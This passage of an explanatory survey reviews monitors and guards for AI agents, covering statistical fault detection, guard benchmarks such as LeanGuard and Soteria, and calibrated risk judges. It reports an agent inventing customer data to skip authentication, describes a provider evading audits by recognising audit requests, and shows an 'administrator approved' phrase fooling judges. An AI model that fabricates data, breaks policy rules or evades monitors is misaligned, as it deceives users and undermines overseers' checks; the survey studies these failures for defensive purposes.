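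Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes bugs in programs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls 25% of the time. A program called a probabilistic model checker uses such figures to calculate the chance that the agent will succeed, the expected number of steps and the chance that it will never attempt a fix. A high expected number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, and the monitor can alert someone or stop the run.

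AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Developers have to define the states by hand, and Koohestani reports no measurements of how often the monitor detects a problem or raises a false alarm.

Updating the probabilities can also hide a departure. If the agent gradually stops searching the code, the probabilities will shift to match, and the new habit will look normal. To report the change, a monitor needs to keep the old probabilities and test whether recent behaviour still fits them.

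### Counting disagreements

A test that compares a system with its reference has to allow for some harmless disagreements. Suppose the two normally disagree in 1% of cases, and a fault raises this to 3%. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, examines cases one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence favors one of these rates strongly enough over the other.

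The test keeps a running score, S, which starts at zero. Each case changes S by the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 3% than at 1%. After d disagreements and a agreements:

S = d × ln(0.03/0.01) + a × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 1.099d − 0.0204a

One disagreement therefore raises S about as much as 54 agreements lower it. If the designer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing the fault, the limits are ±ln(0.99/0.01), or about ±4.6. The monitor reports a fault when S reaches 4.6 and a normal rate when S reaches −4.6. The table shows the score when disagreements occur at exactly the expected rate.

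| Cases checked | Score at a 1% rate | Score at a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.92 | 1.32 |
| 200 | −1.84 | 2.63 |
| 300 | −2.77 | 3.95 |
| 400 | −3.69 | 5.26 |

At a 3% rate, the average change per case is 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or about 0.0132. The test ends at the upper limit 99% of the time and at the lower limit 1% of the time, so its average final score is about 0.98 × 4.595, or 4.50. The average number of cases is:

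4.50 / 0.0132 ≈ 340

The true average is a little higher, because the last disagreement usually carries the score past the limit. If the rate is still 1%, the test needs about 490 cases on average to reach the other conclusion.

A monitor that runs all the time has to start a new test after each normal result. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, it would raise one about every 49,000 cases, which could mean 20 a day for a service that checks a million requests a day. Reducing that chance to one in a million would cut false alarms to about one in 500 million cases, while raising the average number of cases needed to detect the fault only to about 1,000.

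The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Anthropic's routing error would have violated this assumption, because the same users kept reaching the wrong servers. A monitor that checked 340 messages from one conversation could have found faults in all of them or in none. Sampling each case from a different user would largely avoid the problem.

### Rare and deliberate departures

Rarer faults take many more cases to detect. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the rate of disagreement rises from 1% to about 1.01%, and a test with the same error rates would need about 9 million cases on average to detect it. By then, the fault would have affected about 900 of them.

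A rare fault is easier to detect if each instance is extreme. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most probable tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the DiFR scores failed to separate this bug from normal hardware differences, but counting only the scores above a very high cut-off separated them perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such statistics at once, because the best one depends on the fault.

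An attacker who causes a departure can also choose where it occurs. Suppose an attacker changes the answers to 10 requests out of a million, and an auditor checks a random 1%. The sample has about a 10% chance of including any of the 10. If it does, the auditor sees one extra disagreement among about 100 harmless ones.

A dishonest provider can evade detection even more effectively by recognising audit requests. Karvonen and colleagues checked public providers with the randomness turned off, so that the verifier didn't need to know the seed. They point out that a provider could serve the correct model for such requests and a cheaper one for all the others. No number of audit requests would reveal this, because their disagreement rate would stay normal. The auditor has to sample ordinary traffic instead, which requires the provider to let users set the seed. If only auditors set it, the provider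 could identify their requests by the presence of a seed.

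## Do guards make AI agents safer, and at what cost?

A guard can block every prohibited tool call and still leave an agent unable to do its job. Evaluations therefore need at least three measures:

- the share of unsafe actions that the guard blocks
- the share of compliant actions that it falsely blocks
- the share of tasks that the agent completes both correctly and safely, called safe success.

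Suppose a guard stops the shop's agent from reading Sofia Li's order before authenticating her. The first measure improves at once, but the third improves only if the agent then authenticates her and finishes the return. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, notes that a guard that refuses everything is trivially safe but useless.

### The verifier tax

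*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Two small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each ran every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 2,970 runs in total. In the first, the agent's calls ran unchecked. In the other two, the same language model planned the next step, wrote the call and then judged it. The judge received the company's policy rules in only one of these, the guarded set-up in the table below.

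When the judge rejected a call, the model could revise it, but after three rejections in a row the last version ran anyway. The guard was therefore not sound, although this happened in only 28 runs. An audit program later searched every run for three kinds of violation: acting before authentication, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using invented data.

| Model and domain | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, guard | Safe success, no guard | Safe success, guard |
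|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The paper's main result is that the guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. The 94% comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Safe success was also below 5% without the guard, so the guard didn't cause the low figures, though it didn't raise them much either.

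Most of the failures in that setting come from invented data, which the audit found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe, 12345", and the lookup tool accepted this. The judge's instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, so a judge that followed them would have let this call through. The 94% figure therefore probably leaves out many of the violations the audit counted.

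Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover after a block. However, a rejection alone made little difference to whether these agents completed the task. They completed it in 18.7% of runs where the judge rejected something but no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither problem. The agents seldom finished either way, and most of the runs they did finish included a rule violation.

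The term "verifier tax" originally meant the extra computing. The two set-ups with a judge used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many language model calls as the unchecked agent, and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Some of the extra computing went to the planning step, which a guard doesn't need.

### Gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, got a very different result with four short pieces of ordinary code, which they call gates. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, and the others check baggage changes, passenger numbers and whether the agent has read a record before changing it.

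Adding the gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench from 29.6% to 42.0%, with five runs per task. A run counts as a success if the database ends in the correct state. In a second experiment with 15 new runs per task, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

Blocking a call can help an agent finish its task, because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. Once the agent has cancelled the wrong booking, the task has usually failed, but the agent gets no error message. Such silent failures made up 78% of the unguarded agent's failures. A gate that blocks the cancellation leaves the booking intact and gives the agent a reason to try something else.

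In one task, the customer lies about the circumstances to get a forbidden cancellation. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 handled it correctly in all 16 gated runs and in at most 1 of 16 without the gates. The gate reads the facts from the database, so the customer's story has no effect. But an agent doesn't always recover after a gate blocks it. In another task, the agent kept triggering the same gate and failed all five times.

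The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a rise that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with a correct solution of the task, for the four gates and a fifth they had considered.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocks that were false |
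|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| Reading a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, even though it was simple code based on a written policy. The overall gain hid this error. The cancellation gate was the only one of the five whose removal lowered success.

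The same approach didn't help in retail, where success on eight tasks went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. The retail tools already reject most forbidden changes, so there were few left for the gates to block, and a mistake in one gate blocked some corrected calls. With the stronger GPT-5.2, airline success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that experiment. The gates were also written and tested on the same set of tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

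### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in at least four ways that could account for their results:

- **The check.** The gates read the database. The judge in the other study was the same small language model that had proposed the call.
- **The violations.** The gates blocked changes that would have ruined the final result. An invented identity often leaves the final result correct, so blocking it does nothing for task success.
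- **The measure.** Sah and colleagues excluded any run with a violation. Reddy and colleagues looked only at the final database, so a run could count as a success even if the agent skipped a step such as asking for confirmation.
- **The tasks.** The second study used a newer benchmark with corrected answers, and a different language model.

No experiment has changed these one at a time, but two later studies help separate them. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) enforced exact rules written in Lean on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. On τ²-bench, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 68.9% with a guard that reported only that a call had not run, and 70.9% with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% could be due to chance.

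Whether an exact check raises task success therefore also depends on how often the unguarded agent ruins a task by breaking a rule. Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 unguarded runs and found that forbidden calls had definitely changed the database in only 28. In the airline study, by contrast, silent wrong changes were the main reason for failure, so the gates had many more tasks to save.

After LeanGuard blocked an action, agents rarely met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. They did so for 5.5% of blocked actions without an explanation and 9.1% with one. These rates are hard to interpret because some blocked actions should never have happened, and giving up on those was correct.

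The second study, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), supports a more hopeful view. The agent writes a plan before it acts, and a program verifier called Dafny checks the plan against the policy. If the plan fails, the agent gets an error report and tries again until the plan passes or its attempts run out. A guard then checks each call during the run. If the guard blocks one, the agent can look at the plan for another way forward. The table gives the results for the 50 airline tasks, where the existing guards are AgentSpec and two others.

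| Agent's language model | Completed, no guard | Safe success, no guard | Safe success, best existing guard | Safe success, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48% | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 28% | 36% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 26% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% | 56% | 88% |

He et al. also measured what the guard adds to the plan. With the plan alone, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the tasks, but only 38% without a violation. Adding the guard removed all the violations and left completion at 62%. So for this agent, blocking turned unsafe successes into safe ones. Sah et al. had looked for this effect and not found it.

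The experiment favours Soteria in two ways. The experiment counts violations of the same 24 formulas that the guard enforces, so finding no violations is nearly guaranteed. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while they audited the results. With 50 tasks and one run of each, chance could easily move a score by 7 points. Most of the gains are larger than that, but an independent test with a fixed policy would be more convincing.

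The results were less favourable on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files and documents. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the 43 tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the violations would have done.

### A policy that permits too little

A guard can have no false blocks and still prevent most useful work, because blocking an action the user needs does not count as a false block if the policy prohibits that action.

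Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a policy that let the agent read data but not change anything. Attacks placed directly in the agent's instructions succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it. For attacks hidden in the data the agent read, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 12.5% instead of 53.1%, because many required a change the policy did not authorise.

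In the telecom part of the benchmark, ordinary tasks rarely involve changes. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks there from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%. The same guard severely disrupted ordinary work in other businesses, so a single figure for how much guards reduce task completion would mean little.

LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it offers little protection when the harm is in what the agent writes to the user. In customer service and travel, such attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% without it.

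### The best a fallible judge can do

The guards in LeanGuard and Soteria enforce rules about facts that software can look up. For rules that depend on a judgement, such as the ban on emailing personal information, Ray also works out what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong.

Suppose a judge sorts calls into three levels of risk. In a test with 100 violating calls and 100 compliant ones, the results are:

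| Judge's rating | Violating calls | Compliant calls |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 70 | 5 |
| Medium risk | 20 | 15 |
| Low risk | 10 | 80 |

The guard sees only the rating, so all it can choose is which ratings to block. The best policy starts with the rating that has the most violating calls for each compliant one, and then moves down the list. This gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate:

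| What the guard blocks | Violations missed | Compliant calls falsely blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| High risk | 30% | 5% |
| High risk, and half of medium risk at random | 20% | 12.5% |
| High and medium risk | 10% | 20% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

No other rule based on the same ratings can do better. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics that Ray applies to guards. Some violations get the lowest rating, so this guard would have to block everything to catch them all.

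Only better information can change the limit, and the judge must be able to use it. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction for one call coming from the user and the instruction for the other from untrusted data. A judge that saw only the call couldn't tell them apart. When judges also saw where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs, a 3-billion-parameter judge in 15, and a 0.5-billion-parameter judge in none.

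Small error rates also add up over a long run. If a guard has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation and an agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### What calibration certifies

Most judges give a numerical risk score, and the designer must choose the score at which the guard starts blocking. Conformal calibration sets this threshold with a guarantee that the chance of letting a violation through is at most δ, a limit the designer picks. The designer collects n examples of violations and has the judge score them. For a single decision, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n scores, where k is (n + 1)δ rounded down.

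With 99 examples and δ = 5%, k is 5. A new violation that resembles the examples is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the fifth-lowest example is at most 5 in 100. This bound holds regardless of how good the judge is or how its scores are distributed.

With 17 examples, however, (n + 1)δ is 0.9, which rounds down to 0, so no score is low enough to be safe and the guard must block everything. The designer needs at least 19 examples to avoid this. The simplest way to limit the risk over a run of 20 decisions to 5% is to divide δ by 20, which raises the minimum to 399 examples. Ray also describes a method that avoids this division by calibrating on whole runs.

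The guarantee does not limit false blocks, so a poor judge can satisfy it by blocking nearly everything. The table illustrates this with the average false-block rate for four Qwen judges at three values of δ, measured on a set of 60 labelled tool calls.

| Size of judge (weights) | δ = 5% | δ = 10% | δ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 58% | 15% |
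| 7 billion | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 100% | 4% | 0% |

At 5%, even the good judges block everything because there are too few examples. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets and runs, so a particular guard may do worse. And it requires new violations to resemble the old ones, but an attacker can make them different. Ray added a short phrase to violating requests, claiming that an administrator had approved them. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The results for the other three, including two Claude models, were inconclusive.

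### Twenty-three judges on the same requests

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them legitimate and 35 from attackers. When a legitimate instruction was paired at random with an attacker's, the judges gave the attacker's the higher risk score 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge. Larger models were not consistently better. No judge was detectably better than Gemma 2, which has 9 billion weights, but the sample was too small to show that the judges were equally good.

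At δ = 5%, calibration made all 23 judges block everything. At 10%, the guard based on Gemma 2 missed about 1% of the attackers' instructions and blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. Of the 92 combinations of judge and δ (four values of δ were tested), 24 blocked everything, and in 26 the data supported a miss rate within the target. In the other 42, the measured rate was within the target, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

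These results may understate how well the judges would perform in use, because they were given only the text of each instruction, without the surrounding conversation, and some of the attackers' instructions look harmless on their own. Products sold as guardrails have the same limit. Llama Guard 3, a filter trained to recognise harmful content, missed 46% of the attackers' instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the legitimate ones.

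Guards trained for this work also raise false alarms and miss real problems. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses 575 mistakes by a model that judges agents' actions step by step, of which 307 were false alarms and 268 were misses. In the largest group of false alarms, the agent had met suspicious text and dealt with it safely.

### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray proves that test scores and recordings of unguarded agents can't always predict how an agent will perform with a guard. For example, two agents might behave identically without a guard, both proposing the same violation as their first action. When a guard blocks that action, the first agent stops, but the second proposes a different violation. The guard must therefore intervene once for the first agent and at least twice for the second. The unguarded recordings can't distinguish the two agents because they don't show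 how either responds to being blocked.

Ray ran a small agent on AgentDojo 949 times in each of three conditions. The agent and the judges were Qwen models, and the two guards used different thresholds.

| Guard | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-weight judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-weight judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

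The stricter guard stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 runs, no attack succeeded even without a guard, yet the stricter guard blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. Across all tasks, the lighter guard's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

Ray then repeated 389 of the runs and compared them in pairs. With the stricter guard, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unguarded run and 5 only in the guarded one. With the lighter guard, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only under a guard as proof that blocking redirected the agent. That is plausible, but some may be ordinary variation between runs. When Ray repeated the experiment on the same 389 cases, successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 without a guard and rose from 4 to 9 with the stricter guard.

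The tests of Tether and of temporal rules replayed recordings, so they couldn't show how blocking would change an agent's next step.

### Time and money

How much computation a guard adds depends mostly on whether it calls a language model. The gates in the airline study made no such calls and did only a few database reads. Sah and colleagues' judge, together with the planning step, raised GPT-OSS-20B's average from 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per airline task.

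Soteria pays for planning. The table gives the average fee per task for the agent's language model, in US dollars.

| Agent's language model | Airline, no guard | Airline, Soteria | Toolathlon, no guard | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.020 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.076 | 0.132 | 0.341 | 0.083 |
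| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.318 | 0.796 | 0.972 | 0.431 |

Airline tasks cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much with Soteria, because it makes a new plan each time the customer says something. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and the guarded agents cost less on them, which He and colleagues attribute to fewer wasted steps. Part of the saving may come from agents stopping earlier, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also completed fewer of these tasks with Soteria.

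Explaining a block reduced repeated attempts with LeanGuard, as it did in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Naming the broken rule cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Sankar and colleagues also built a search for a small change that would make a blocked call comply, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found one, with a proof, for 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value, usually in about 2 milliseconds. So far they have tried this only on recordings, and a compliant call may still not be what the customer wanted.

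Few studies report delays in a comparable way. Dantas and colleagues compared six systems and found that only AgentSpec had its overhead reported in milliseconds. Kamath and colleagues did report task times for Agent-C, so Dantas and colleagues go too far when they write that no study in their survey measured the effect on total task time.

### How reliable is this evidence?

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scale developed for medical research, to rate the evidence for nine main claims from their 38 studies. Each rating starts at "high" and drops one level for each of these problems found: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, tests unlike real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at "very low", meaning further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Most of those seven rest on a single study each.

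The two claims rated "moderate" are that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually produce grammatically valid formulas when they translate rules into temporal logic. Neither is about whether guards work. The claim that exact enforcement achieves full compliance in narrow domains is rated "very low", as is the claim that there is a verifier tax.

The survey states the verifier tax as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the safe success rate. The original figures don't support this, because the rate was just as low without the guard. The "very low" rating is still reasonable for the broader idea that blocking actions doesn't lead to safely completed tasks, because the evidence came from one benchmark and two small models. Such a rating means that later results may differ, as they did with Soteria, where 60% to 88% of airline tasks ended safely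 and correctly.

The grades involve some judgement. GRADE normally starts studies without random assignment at "low", and Dantas and colleagues note that readers who prefer that convention should lower every rating by one level. One person selected the studies in May 2026, although three of the authors later repeated the search and largely agreed. The gate study, LeanGuard and Soteria appeared after that search.

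More benchmark results would not settle how guards perform in real businesses. The experiments with gates, LeanGuard, Soteria and Ray's judges all used simulated customers, accounts or attacks. Dantas and colleagues compared the overhead of six systems. They list only LlamaFirewall as running in production, at Meta, and give no figure for its delay. Auto GCAS has a count of pilots who would otherwise have died, but these studies include no comparable count of real losses prevented by guards on AI agents, or of real customers wrongly refused.
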